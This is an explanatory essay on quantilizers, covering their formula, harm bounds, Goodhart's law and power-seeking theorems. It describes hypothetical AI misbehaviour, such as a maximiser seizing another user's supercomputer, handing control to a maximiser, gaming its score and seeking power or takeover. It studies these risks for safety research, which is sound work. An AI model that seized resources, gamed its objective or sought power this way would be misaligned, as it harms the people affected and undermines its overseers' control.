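# Whether the most effective actions tend to be extreme, and why an AI might choose at random among its best options

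## What the question is and where it comes from

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent. It ranks its possible actions by how useful they look, keeps the best few per cent, and picks one at random. Theorists of artificial intelligence more often describe an ideal agent as a maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest predicted usefulness. The quantilizer was proposed because people can rarely write down everything they care about, and an agent that pursues an incomplete goal as hard as it can may reach it in a way that nobody wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, introduced the design in an announcement titled *New paper*. Its example is an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and which gives no weight to the crash it might cause.

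The design raises two questions. Do the actions that look most useful also tend to be extreme? And why should the agent choose at random instead of always taking the action at the 95th percentile?

A common short answer, that a random pick from the top tenth of actions will mostly be mild, combines two independent claims. The first is that harmful actions are concentrated at the top of the ranking, and the second is that choosing at random protects people who don't know which actions are harmful. Designers who knew that all the harmful actions were in the top 1% could exclude that 1%, as some proposals do, without any randomness. But randomness might help designers who had no idea where in the ranking the harmful actions were, even if the top were no worse than the middle.

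### How the agent chooses

An AI could be given the task of computing as many digits of pi as possible within a year. A person with this job would do something reasonable, such as finding a good program or perhaps renting a faster computer. A maximiser, which always takes the most effective action, might work out that it could compute far more digits by taking over somebody else's supercomputer, and it would then do so.

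A quantilizer starts from a list of candidate actions, each with a probability. It predicts how many digits each action would yield, ranks the actions by that number, keeps only the top portion, and draws one action from it at random.

The prediction is the *score*, a stand-in for what people want. The *true value* of an action is how good it is by everything the AI's designers care about, including what the score leaves out (the other users of the supercomputer, the law, the electricity bill). *Harm* is the amount by which the score overstates the true value. An action with a score of 100 and a true value of 30 has a harm of 70. The word is slightly misleading, because an action that scores high but turns out to be useless has a large harm even if it injures no one. Under the basic model's assumptions, harm is never negative, so the score is never below the true value.

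*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides true value in the same way, into an explicit reward that the designers write down and an implicit reward that they don't. Harm is the implicit reward with its sign reversed. The agent has no access to the implicit reward, so it ranks actions without it.

The candidate actions and their probabilities come from the *base distribution*, a source the designers trust. The usual suggestion is to ask many people to do the task and train a model to imitate them. Vanessa Kosoy explained in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) that the base distribution marks out the region where a stand-in is useful. An agent that optimises the stand-in aggressively is likely to end up outside that region.

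The probability of action a under the base distribution is p(a), and the fraction the quantilizer keeps is q, say 0.1 for the top tenth. The quantilizer takes action a with probability p(a)/q if a is in the top band, and with probability zero otherwise. Dividing by q makes the remaining probabilities sum to one. The formula needs a small adjustment for ties and for an action that straddles the edge of the band. The straddling action gets whatever probability the actions above it leave over.

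The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the pi task. It lists four actions from lowest to highest score, with the chance that each kind of agent takes each one.

| Action | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Always the 95th percentile | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a standard program on an office laptop | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rent a server for the year | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
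| Build a dedicated machine | 9.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 100% | 0 |
| Take over a supercomputer | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0 | 100% |

When q is 0.1, the agent takes over the supercomputer in one run out of a thousand. That is ten times as often as the people it imitates, whereas the maximiser does it in every run. When q is 0.01, the agent does it in one run out of a hundred.

Carey calls q the "leniency". At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximiser, but only over the actions that the base distribution contains. An action with zero probability in the base distribution is never chosen, because zero divided by q is still zero.

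The 95th-percentile rule also looks good in the table, because it always builds the dedicated machine and never touches the supercomputer, which the quantilizer sometimes does. But the table treats the many ways to build a machine as one action. Suppose there are 999 of them, each with a base probability of 0.01%. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer spreads its choices over a thousand actions and takes each in about one run in a thousand, while the fixed-percentile rule builds the same machine every time. If that machine has a flaw that the score ignores, such as drawing too much power for the building's wiring, the rule overloads the wiring in every run. Designers who use the rule therefore need good reasons to believe that the action at that exact rank is safe.

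When actions are split this finely, a system could list thousands of trivial variations on the plan to seize the supercomputer. An agent that drew evenly from the list would then be more likely to choose that plan. A quantilizer would not, because it draws in proportion to the base distribution, where all the variations together have the same 0.01% probability as the original plan. This assumes that the model behind the base distribution imitates people accurately, including how often they choose rare plans.

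### Rare, large or harmful

Whether effective actions are extreme depends largely on what "extreme" means, and people use the word in at least three senses. An action can be rare among ordinary choices, which in the model means it has a low probability under the base distribution. It can have large effects. It can also be harmful in ways the score doesn't measure.

Computing pi in COBOL, an old programming language for business records, is very rare, but it has no effect on the rest of the world and does no harm. A central bank that raises interest rates at a scheduled meeting affects millions of people, but this is ordinary for a central bank and may be the right thing to do. Clearing a colleague's old files off a shared disk to make room for more digits of pi is harmful, but its effect is small and it is common in some offices.

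The stock examples tend to be extreme in every sense at once, which makes the senses easy to confuse. MIRI describes an AI tasked with curing cancer that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. The plan has huge effects and is plainly harmful, but MIRI calls it "bizarre", which here means that the base distribution rarely produces it. MIRI makes the same point about AI systems that seize control of resources. If such policies are bizarre relative to the base distribution, a quantilizer is less likely to adopt them.

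The formula uses only one of these properties, rarity. The probability p(a) doesn't measure how large an action's effects are, and the score by definition leaves out the harm. So a quantilizer keeps rare actions fairly rare, which makes an agent safer only to the extent that the harmful actions are rare. If the people it imitates often clear their colleagues' files, and doing so yields more digits, a quantilizer will tend to clear files more often than they do.

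This also means that "mild" describes a quantilizer only loosely. It may still take actions with very large effects if those actions are normal for whoever supplied the base distribution. For example, a quantilizer that imitates central bankers will move interest rates.

### Measuring the distance from ordinary behaviour

If safety comes from staying near the base distribution, then how we measure "near" matters. Two measures recur in the literature, and the same agent can score quite differently on them.

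One measure is the largest ratio, across all actions, between the probability that the agent takes an action and that action's probability under the base distribution. Carey gives a short proof that this ratio never exceeds 1/q for a quantilizer. With q at 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This ceiling also limits a quantilizer's expected harm to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. In the finely divided version of the pi example, the fixed-percentile rule makes an action with a base probability of 0.01% certain, a ratio of 10,000. The maximiser does the same with the supercomputer. By this measure the two are equally far from ordinary behaviour, even though the fixed-percentile rule has a fairly modest target.

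The other measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the same ratio over the actions the agent takes. If Q(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a, the KL divergence is the sum, over all actions, of Q(a) × ln(Q(a)/p(a)). When no action straddles the edge of the top band, every action inside it has the same ratio of 1/q, so the average is ln(1/q), or about 2.3 for q = 0.1. The KL divergence is about 9.2 for both the fixed-percentile rule and the maximiser in the pi example. In bits, which use base-two logarithms, it is about 3.3 for a quantilizer over the top tenth and about 6.6 for one over the top hundredth.

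So far the two measures agree on the order, but they disagree about agents that behave normally nearly all the time. An agent might follow the base distribution in 99 runs out of 100 and, in the remaining run, take one drastic action that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution. Its largest ratio would be about 10,000, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.08, far less than that of the quantilizer with q at 0.1, because the drastic action has a weight of 1% in the average.

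This matters because developers who train a language model on human feedback usually add a penalty that grows with the model's KL divergence from the version they started with. That divergence can be small even if the model takes a drastic action in one run out of a hundred. Keeping the largest ratio small prevents this, as long as the action was rare enough to begin with. For example, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would take the one-in-a-million action at most once in 100,000 runs.

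### Where the idea came from

Jessica Taylor developed the quantilizer as a research fellow at MIRI in 2015 and 2016. Much of the early debate took place on LessWrong, a discussion site whose index page *Quantilization* lists two of her posts. In September 2015 she derived the design from a limit on how much harm an agent may cause. In January 2016 she presented it as a way of avoiding Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people use it to guide their decisions. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, is in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a collection of papers from a 2016 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

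MIRI presented the idea as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an action that meets some minimum standard instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing agent seems less likely to find extraordinary strategies, and MIRI accepts that this reduces the benefits of a very capable system as well as the risks. But plain satisficing has a well-known flaw. The standard doesn't determine which acceptable action the agent takes, so the agent may build a maximiser to do the job, since a maximiser will meet almost any standard.

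The quantilizer fills that gap by giving every action a definite probability. MIRI argues that if handing over control to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution, the agent will avoid it, even when it has the highest score. "Avoid" is a bit strong, because the formula can multiply the probability of handing over by as much as 1/q, where q is the top fraction of actions the agent chooses from. The protection therefore depends on how unlikely that move was to begin with and how small the designers make q.

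Carey credits Taylor with the first formal proposal against specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the explicit reward but badly by its designers' actual wishes. He also reports that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at the same method in 2017 while working on planning. They scored each plan by its performance in a learned model of the world. Taylor's agent has a wrong or incomplete goal, whereas their planner can have exactly the right goal and still overrate a plan because its model of the world is wrong. A quantilizer can address both problems because its method doesn't depend on why a score is too high.

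In 2018, Kosoy extended the design to an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, with an unknown penalty in the reward at each step. For finite problems of this kind, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with problem size, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

LessWrong's description of the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than "a practical buildable design" seems too pessimistic for wide bands. Anyone with a model that imitates people and a way to score its output can draw many samples, note the 90th-percentile score, and keep drawing until a new sample beats it. Narrow bands are harder because finding one qualifying action takes 1/q draws on average, where q is the fraction of samples that qualify. The top tenth takes ten draws, and the top millionth takes a million. If the useful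 actions are too rare to find by sampling, the agent has to search for them, and outside special cases such as Kosoy's, it is unclear how to make a search return a properly random member of the top band.

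## Arguments that a ranking by usefulness favours extreme actions

A quantilizer gives up some predicted usefulness so that it rarely takes the top-ranked action. This makes sense only if top-ranked actions tend to have something wrong with them. Researchers have given four reasons to expect this: the score leaves things out, it contains errors, it can break down on unfamiliar actions, and it tends to favour actions that keep many outcomes reachable. These reasons are independent and support different senses of "extreme".

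### What the score leaves out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the problem of omissions in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

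A ranking by usefulness favours extreme actions because the agent can sacrifice things its score leaves out to get more of what the score measures. Suppose an agent that computes digits of pi already uses 90% of an office's computers, and the other 10% would yield another million digits. Its score gives no weight to the colleagues who need those machines, so it takes them, just as it would take the last 1% if it already had 99%.

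In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this claim. In their model, people want more of each of several goods, but resources are limited, so raising one good far enough means lowering another. The agent's score counts only some of the goods and always rises with them. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every good left out of the score is at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the agent could raise its score by giving up a little of that good and spending the freed resource on a good that counts, so the state would not be final.

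This result alone doesn't establish harm, because the lowest possible level might be tolerable. An example with two goods shows what else is needed. Let x be the computing time that the pi project gets, relative to its normal share, and let y be the same for everyone else in the office. The total is fixed, so x + y = 0. The score is x. The true value is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), an invented formula that makes the normal split worth zero. Under this formula, extra time for either side brings diminishing gains, while cuts do increasing harm.

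| Pi project, x (the score) | Everyone else, y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | −2 | −5.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.4 |

If the project starts short of time, at x = −1, the agent's first steps raise the true value, because the project gains more than everyone else loses. Past the normal split, the true value falls faster and faster. If the office guarantees its staff at least y = −1, the agent has to stop at x = 1, and the true value returns to where it started. If y can fall to −5, the outcome is a disaster.

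Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. For any level of true value, however low, the agent will eventually push the world down to that level or below it, provided that a good outside the score can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete score and every optimisation method if the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Without this condition, the guarantee of harm fails for some incomplete score.

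They illustrate it with a content recommendation system. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but users' limited attention restricts the total. The system's score counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the system increases this score, true value rises at first, levels off, and then drops quickly. The same happens for every other pair of goods the designers could have chosen.

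The theorem supports calling the actions "extreme" in two senses. They change the goods outside the score a lot, and the change is harmful if those goods can fall far enough. The theorem doesn't show that such actions are rare, and some are common, such as managers neglecting whatever nobody measures.

The result also applies only to maximisers, because it describes where optimisation ends. An agent that stops early can do well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small gains in score are real gains if the score counts the goods that people currently value most per unit of resource, and if the agent doesn't waste the other goods. In the table, this holds until x reaches zero. Beyond that point, an hour is worth more to the rest of the office than to the pi project.

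The most doubtful assumption is that all goods compete for the same resource. In the model, sacrificing any good that the score leaves out always raises the score. Real agents often gain nothing from such a sacrifice. For example, an agent scored on how many digits of pi it computes could compute more by taking over the office computers, but not by digging up the office garden, so it would probably leave the garden alone.

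### Overrated actions rise to the top

Even a score that leaves nothing out is only an estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, it tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. An option reaches the top partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high.

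Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, all of it error. With ten options the figure is about 1.5, and with a thousand it is about 3.2. A longer list gives error more chances to produce a winner. (Errors run in both directions here, so the score underrates some options. The basic model of a quantilizer excludes that case.)

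This is a weaker reason to avoid the top of the ranking than it seems. Suppose the true values also vary, independently of the errors, and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An action's expected true value is then half its score. The table compares three ways to choose an action.

| How the agent chooses | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the 95th percentile | 2.3 | 1.2 |
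| At random from the top 5% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| The best of 1,000 draws | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The agent that takes the best of 1,000 has the largest disappointment but still does better than the other two. Harm rises with the score in this case, but so does true value. The curse by itself means that the best-looking actions are less good than they look, which is no reason to avoid them. This conclusion can change if very large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

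The expected disappointment from the curse also shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. If one option is far better than the rest, a modest error rarely changes which one ranks first. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some wrong figures in the original paper but did not change this pattern.

The argument does apply to rare actions, because people usually know less about them. Suppose a list has 1,000 actions, all truly worth zero, and the error in the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 990 familiar actions and 3 for the ten unfamiliar ones. On average, two or three unfamiliar actions will score above 2, compared with about 0.03 familiar ones. The unfamiliar actions make up 1% of the list but about 99% of those scoring above 2, even if none of them is dangerous.

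The standard remedy is a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards a typical value, and moves less reliable estimates further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar article that the blogger co-wrote a year later. In a hierarchical analysis, the whole set of estimates helps to determine how far each one moves. In the table, where all the errors have the same spread, the correction halves every score. This removes the disappointment but doesn't change the order, so the agent still takes the same action. On the list with unfamiliar actions, the correction would change the order.

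A Bayesian correction can sometimes recover the true value almost exactly. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a case in which true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the score is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal odds. A score of 10.4 could mean a true value of 0.4 or 20.4, but 20.4 is practically impossible, so a Bayesian would settle on 0.4. However, Demski and Garrabrant also warn that such calculations often require too much computation, and that the result is trustworthy only if the assumed probabilities fit the world well enough.

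### Outside the range where the score worked

The errors described so far are of the same kind throughout the ranking. A score can also work well on ordinary actions but fail on unusual ones, for reasons that don't show up in ordinary data. This is one of the four forms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018, and that Demski and Garrabrant summarise.

- **Regressional.** The score and the true value are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for one gives less of the other than expected. This is the optimiser's curse. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a worse team than the general link between height and skill suggests.
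- **Extremal.** Optimisation moves into a region where the correlation no longer exists.
- **Causal.** The score and the true value go together, but raising the score doesn't raise the value. People carry umbrellas when it rains, and carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody, or something, manipulates the score. A sufficiently large search can also turn up plans that work in this way, and developers have observed current AI models gaming their scores.

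The extremal form is the most relevant to unusual actions. For example, a farmer might have used between 50 and 150 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare and found that more fertiliser gives a bigger harvest. A straight line fits the results well for every dose the farmer has tried. But an agent that ranks all possible doses by that line will put the largest first, say 2,000 kilograms per hectare, which would kill the crop.

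Here the top action is both rare and harmful, which is the combination a quantilizer can guard against. If the base distribution comes from what farmers do, it gives the 2,000-kilogram dose hardly any probability.

In the fertiliser example, the ranking favours an extreme dose because the score keeps rising beyond the familiar range. If the records had included doses large enough to damage the crop, the farmer would have fitted a curve that rises and then falls, and an ordinary dose would have scored best. Whether the ranking favours unfamiliar actions therefore depends on the shape of the score as well as on how inaccurate it is outside the familiar range.

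Demski and Garrabrant call the extremal form "especially scary" because it may give little or no warning. An agent that optimises weakly stays within the familiar range, where the score works, so testing it does little to predict how a stronger agent would behave. A Bayesian correction would help in principle, if the assumed probabilities covered the risks outside that range. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone's assumptions would stay reliable once a system had optimised its proposals to look good under them.

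The causal form of Goodhart's law shows that a flawed measure needn't lead to extreme actions. An agent that carries an umbrella to make it rain achieves nothing, but the action is common, small and harmless. Demski and Garrabrant say that, roughly, the regressional form appears under the weakest optimisation, followed by the causal, the extremal and the adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. An agent that has got past one kind of failure may therefore be about to meet the next.

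### Keeping options open

The last argument applies even if the score is accurate. An agent that stays switched on and has money and computers can bring about more outcomes than one that doesn't. So whatever the goal is, the best outcome is likely to be one that requires staying switched on and having resources.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with the video game Pac-Man. The player stands at a junction. To the left, a ghost kills him at once. To the right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six possible goals that give 10 points to one of these three outcomes, 5 to another and 0 to the third. For each goal, the table shows the chance that a maximiser chooses death and the chance that a quantilizer does when it picks with equal probability from the two highest-scoring outcomes.

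| Points for death | Points for cherry | Points for apple | Maximiser dies | Quantilizer dies, q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The maximiser stays alive for four of the six goals, and swapping points between outcomes shows why. If a goal makes the maximiser choose death, swapping the points for death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping the points for death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Each goal that favours death therefore produces two that favour survival. No two goals that favour death produce the same one, so at least twice as many goals favour survival as favour death.

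Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions "retargetable" if rearranging the goal redirects the choice like this. They prove that if n different rearrangements each redirect every choice of the smaller set of outcomes towards the larger set, and the resulting goals are all distinct and allowed, then at least n times as many goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If survival led to 500 outcomes instead of two, at least 500 times as many goals would favour it as would favour the alternative.

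The same pattern holds for agents that don't maximise, including one that picks the worst outcome, one that accepts anything above a threshold, one that draws several outcomes at random and keeps the best, and a quantilizer that draws from the top fraction of a uniform distribution over outcomes. In the table, the quantilizer is more likely to survive than to die for two goals, equally likely to do either for four, and more likely to die for none.

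Averaged over the six goals, the maximiser and the quantilizer each die one third of the time. The symmetry between the outcomes makes this true for every q. So if an agent draws evenly from the best-scoring outcomes, widening the band doesn't weaken its average tendency to keep its options open.

A uniform distribution over outcomes is a strange choice for a quantilizer, though, because it gives survival two thirds of the probability before the agent has optimised anything. The design relies on a base distribution in which seizing control is rare. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result also holds for other base distributions if every outcome in the larger set is at least as probable as any outcome in the smaller set. A base distribution in which takeovers are very rare would not meet that condition, so neither the theorem nor the conjecture implies that a quantilizer imitating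 ordinary people would seek power.

The result also depends on what the goals are about. In Montezuma's Revenge, a treasure-hunting game, the player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so most goals about the final screen favour leaving. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless the first move is down the ladder. Most goals about later outcomes then favour climbing down, while most goals about the first move itself favour one of the four moves that lead to death. An agent whose goals were about its immediate actions would be less worrying, but also less useful.

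An algorithm's capability also matters. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, explored so poorly that it could not learn to leave the first room, whatever rewards it was given for collecting items. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be easier to retarget, which would make the tendency stronger.

Turner (2022), in his dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The theorems don't establish that much, because they count rearrangements of goals, and designers don't choose goals by rearranging them at random. Keeping options open can also be common behaviour, since nearly everyone who plays Pac-Man avoids the ghost. It may have large effects, and it becomes harmful when the agent's gains come at other people's expense.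 Showing that they do requires a further premise about scarce resources, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the symmetry argument.

### Tasks whose best action is ordinary

None of the four arguments covers every task. If someone asks for 17 times 24, the best action is to answer 408, which is also what most people would do. More computers or an unusual method would not improve the answer.

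Goals with a limit are another exception. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, questions whether Russell's statement is obviously true. The post accepts that the statement is probably true when the agent pushes a variable to a value that would not occur naturally, but it might not hold when the variables only have to take plausible values. For example, if a factory has an order for 100 widgets and any plan that delivers them earns full marks, cornering the world's steel supply would score no higher than running a normal shift.

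A limit on the goal only works if the designers write it carefully. If the score is the probability of delivering exactly 100 widgets, a second factory, a private power station and armed guards each raise it slightly. An agent trying to remove the last bit of uncertainty can have as much use for control as one trying to make endless widgets.

When a goal is limited, many plans can tie for first place, and the definition of a maximiser doesn't specify which of them it chooses. A quantilizer whose band is narrow enough to include only the tied plans draws among them in proportion to the base distribution, so it will usually run the normal shift.

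Designers can also change the score to count side effects. Turner developed attainable utility preservation, which rewards the agent for its task and penalises it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. If a robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge, later tasks become harder, so the method can penalise the kick even if the designers never anticipated it. In small grid worlds, the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when Turner generated the other tasks at random. It also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules.

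In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this kind of penalty could work because, if the agent keeps every neglected good at its starting level, any gain in a suitably defined score is an equal gain in true value. They add that this is hard in practice, because the agent has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

### Where on the ranking the harm sits

The word "top" can mean the single best-scoring action or the best tenth, and whether a quantilizer helps depends on the difference between the two. Most actions might have low scores and do little harm, while a smaller group has good scores and still does little harm, and a very small number have the best scores and do enormous harm. Alternatively, harm might rise with score all the way, so that no action has both a high score and low harm.

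The table illustrates both pictures with invented numbers. Of 1,000 equally likely actions, 900 score 10, 99 score 50, and one scores 100. The action that scores 100 has a harm of 1,000 in both pictures. In the first, all the others are harmless. In the second, those that score 10 have a harm of 5 and those that score 50 have a harm of 100. Each entry is the average true value of the action taken.

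| Fraction kept, q | Harm only at the tip | Harm rises throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the base distribution) | 13.1 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | 16.1 | −7.7 |
| 0.1 | 40.5 | −58.5 |
| 0.01 | −45 | −135 |
| 0.001 (same as a maximiser) | −900 | −900 |

When only the very top of the ranking is harmful, the width of the band matters a great deal. A band of one tenth works well. A band of one half includes hundreds of mediocre actions, so the agent gains little over imitation. A band of one hundredth is too narrow, because the disastrous action is one of only ten.

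If harm rises throughout the ranking, so that every step towards a higher score makes the outcome worse, a quantilizer won't help at any width. The score is wrong even about ordinary good plans, so the designers would do best to ignore it.

An alternative rule keeps actions by how close their scores are to the best score, not by rank. For example, the agent could draw from all actions that score within 10% of the maximum. This avoids mediocre actions, but it is more likely to leave too few actions to draw from. In the table's first picture, only the disastrous action qualifies, so the average true value is −900.

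The rule works better with a limited goal. If the designers cap the score at 50, 100 actions tie for the maximum, 99 of them harmless, and the average true value returns to 40.5. This requires the designers to know that a safe plan can reach the cap. They might arrange that by asking for one paperclip and giving the agent wire and a tool to bend it.

The four arguments imply different patterns of harm along the ranking. With normally distributed errors, the optimiser's curse makes harm rise gradually along the whole ranking, but slowly enough that true value still rises too. Neglecting some goods does little harm low in the ranking and much more near the top. Harm can jump suddenly where a score fails outside its familiar range, or where a plan becomes possible only once the agent has seized control of something. Designers can plot the scores of as many actions as they like, but not the harm,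 because it depends on what they failed to write down. They therefore have to choose q without knowing which pattern applies.

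## The proof that choosing at random from the top limits expected harm

Designers can limit a quantilizer's expected harm without knowing where harmful actions fall in the ranking. They only need to know k, the average harm of an action drawn from the base distribution. Jessica Taylor proved that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most k/q, where q is the fraction of the base distribution that the agent keeps. She also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected score.

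Knowing k is much easier than knowing which actions are harmful. Carey compares the designers to a teacher who can leave something out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations show it. For example, nobody tells an office worker asked to compute digits of pi not to take over a supercomputer. Hardly any office worker would do that, so the omission does little harm on average and k stays small.

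### Two steps to the limit

The first step is to show that a quantilizer's probability of taking any action is at most 1/q times that action's base probability. If p(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, this means Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q. The bound holds because Q(a) is zero below the top band and exactly p(a)/q inside it.

The remaining case is the action that straddles the edge of the band. If the actions above it have a total base probability of m, their total probability of being chosen is m/q, so the straddling action is chosen with probability 1 − m/q. Because this action reaches or crosses the edge of the band, m + p(a) is at least q. Dividing by q and rearranging gives 1 − m/q ≤ p(a)/q, so its probability is also within the cap.

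The second step brings in harm. Let h(a) be the harm of action a, which is never negative in the basic model. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × h(a) = k/q.

The middle step replaces each Q(a) with something at least as large. This can only raise the total, because no h(a) is negative.

The proof makes no other assumption about h. The harm could come from one action or from thousands, and it could increase or decrease as the score rises.

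The actual harm is often much lower than the limit. Suppose k is 2 and q is 0.05. If all the harm lies inside the top band, the band holds 5% of the probability and all of the harm, so the agent's expected harm reaches the limit of 2/0.05, or 40. If the harm is unrelated to the ranking, the average inside the band is the same as outside it, and the agent's expected harm is 2.

Demski and Garrabrant solve the formula for q. The designers choose the largest expected harm r they will accept and set q to k/r. With k at 2 and r at 20, the agent draws from the top tenth. Demski and Garrabrant find this a little worrying, because designers can keep raising r. Each increase narrows the band and seems to improve the agent's performance, but the risk also grows until something fails, possibly without warning.

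The same proof limits the probability of breaking a rule. If h(a) is 1 for actions that break the rule and 0 for all others, the expected harm is the probability of a violation. If people break the rule once in 10,000 tries, an agent that draws from the top tenth breaks it at most once in 1,000. The proof doesn't require harm and score to be measured in the same units.

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, apply this kind of cap to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. They start from a trusted way of controlling a machine, run it many times and count how often it breaks a safety rule, such as staying clear of obstacles. A thousand runs without a violation give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. With a cap of ten, an agent that makes one choice then has at most a 3% chance of a violation, but this limit grows tenfold with each further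 choice.

### When the score is sometimes too low

Carey extends the proof beyond the basic model, to scores that understate an action's true value by up to some amount c. The limit on expected harm becomes

k/q + c × (1 − q)/q.

The extra term can be large. With k at 2, q at 0.05 and c at 10, it raises the limit from 40 to 230. The limit rises because actions outside the band that turn out better than their scores can offset harm inside it in the overall average. If each of the lower-ranked 95% of actions is 10 better than its score, the actions in the band can have an average harm of 230 while the overall average is only 2. Designers who looked at only the overall average would not notice the harm.

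One solution is to measure the average size of the errors regardless of direction, so that overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. If this average is at most k, the expected harm is at most k/q, even when the score is too low for some actions.

### Why no other rule does better

Like a quantilizer, an agent that imitates the base distribution satisfies the limit, since its expected harm is k, but it doesn't use the score at all. So it is more useful to compare rules that offer the same protection.

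Any rule that keeps expected harm to at most 1/q times the base level for every possible harm function must obey the same cap as the quantilizer, which limits the probability P(b) of each action b to p(b)/q. Suppose a rule exceeds this cap for some action b, and that b is the only harmful action, with a harm of 1/p(b). The expected harm under the base distribution is p(b) × 1/p(b), which is 1. The rule's expected harm is P(b)/p(b), which is more than 1/q, so the rule breaks the limit on expected harm.

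For example, let q be 0.1, and let b have a base probability of 1%. The cap then allows the agent to take b at most 10% of the time. Suppose a rule takes b 15% of the time, b has a harm of 100, and every other action is harmless. The expected harm is 1 at the base probabilities and 15 under the rule, which exceeds the limit of 10.

The cap limits the probability of each action a to p(a)/q, and the agent's probabilities must sum to 1. To get the highest expected score under this cap, the agent gives the top-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the total reaches 1. These actions then have a total base probability of q, so the result is a quantilizer.

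Any other way of assigning the probability leaves some action below its cap while a lower-ranked action gets some probability. Moving a little probability from the lower action to the higher one can be done within the cap, and it raises the expected score, or leaves it unchanged if the two are tied.

Best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, can score lower on average than a quantilizer with the same limit on expected harm. Best-of-n can choose an action a only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n × p(a). Best-of-20 therefore makes an action at most 20 times as likely as it is under p, which is the same cap as for a quantilizer that draws from the top 5%. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 20 draws scores about 95.2 on average, while a random action from the top 5% scores 97.5. Best-of-20 has the lower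 average because sometimes none of its draws are in the top 5%.

The quantilizer's advantage depends on requiring protection whatever the harm function turns out to be. Designers who can rule out some patterns of harm don't need protection against them and may be able to find a rule with a higher score.

### A game against the worst case

In 2016 Taylor restated the problem as a game. The designers have a score, and they know that the average size of its errors under the base distribution is at most k. The agent chooses a probability for each action, and it can also do nothing, which is worth zero. An imagined opponent then chooses the true values to make the agent do as badly as possible while keeping the average error within k.

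The opponent never makes an action better than its score, because this would use up some of the allowed error and help the agent. The whole allowance goes on harm, and the opponent puts it on the action whose probability the agent has multiplied the most. If the agent takes some action 20 times as often as the base distribution does, each unit of average harm that the opponent puts there costs the agent 20 units. The worst case is therefore

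expected score − k × (largest ratio between the agent's probability and the base probability).

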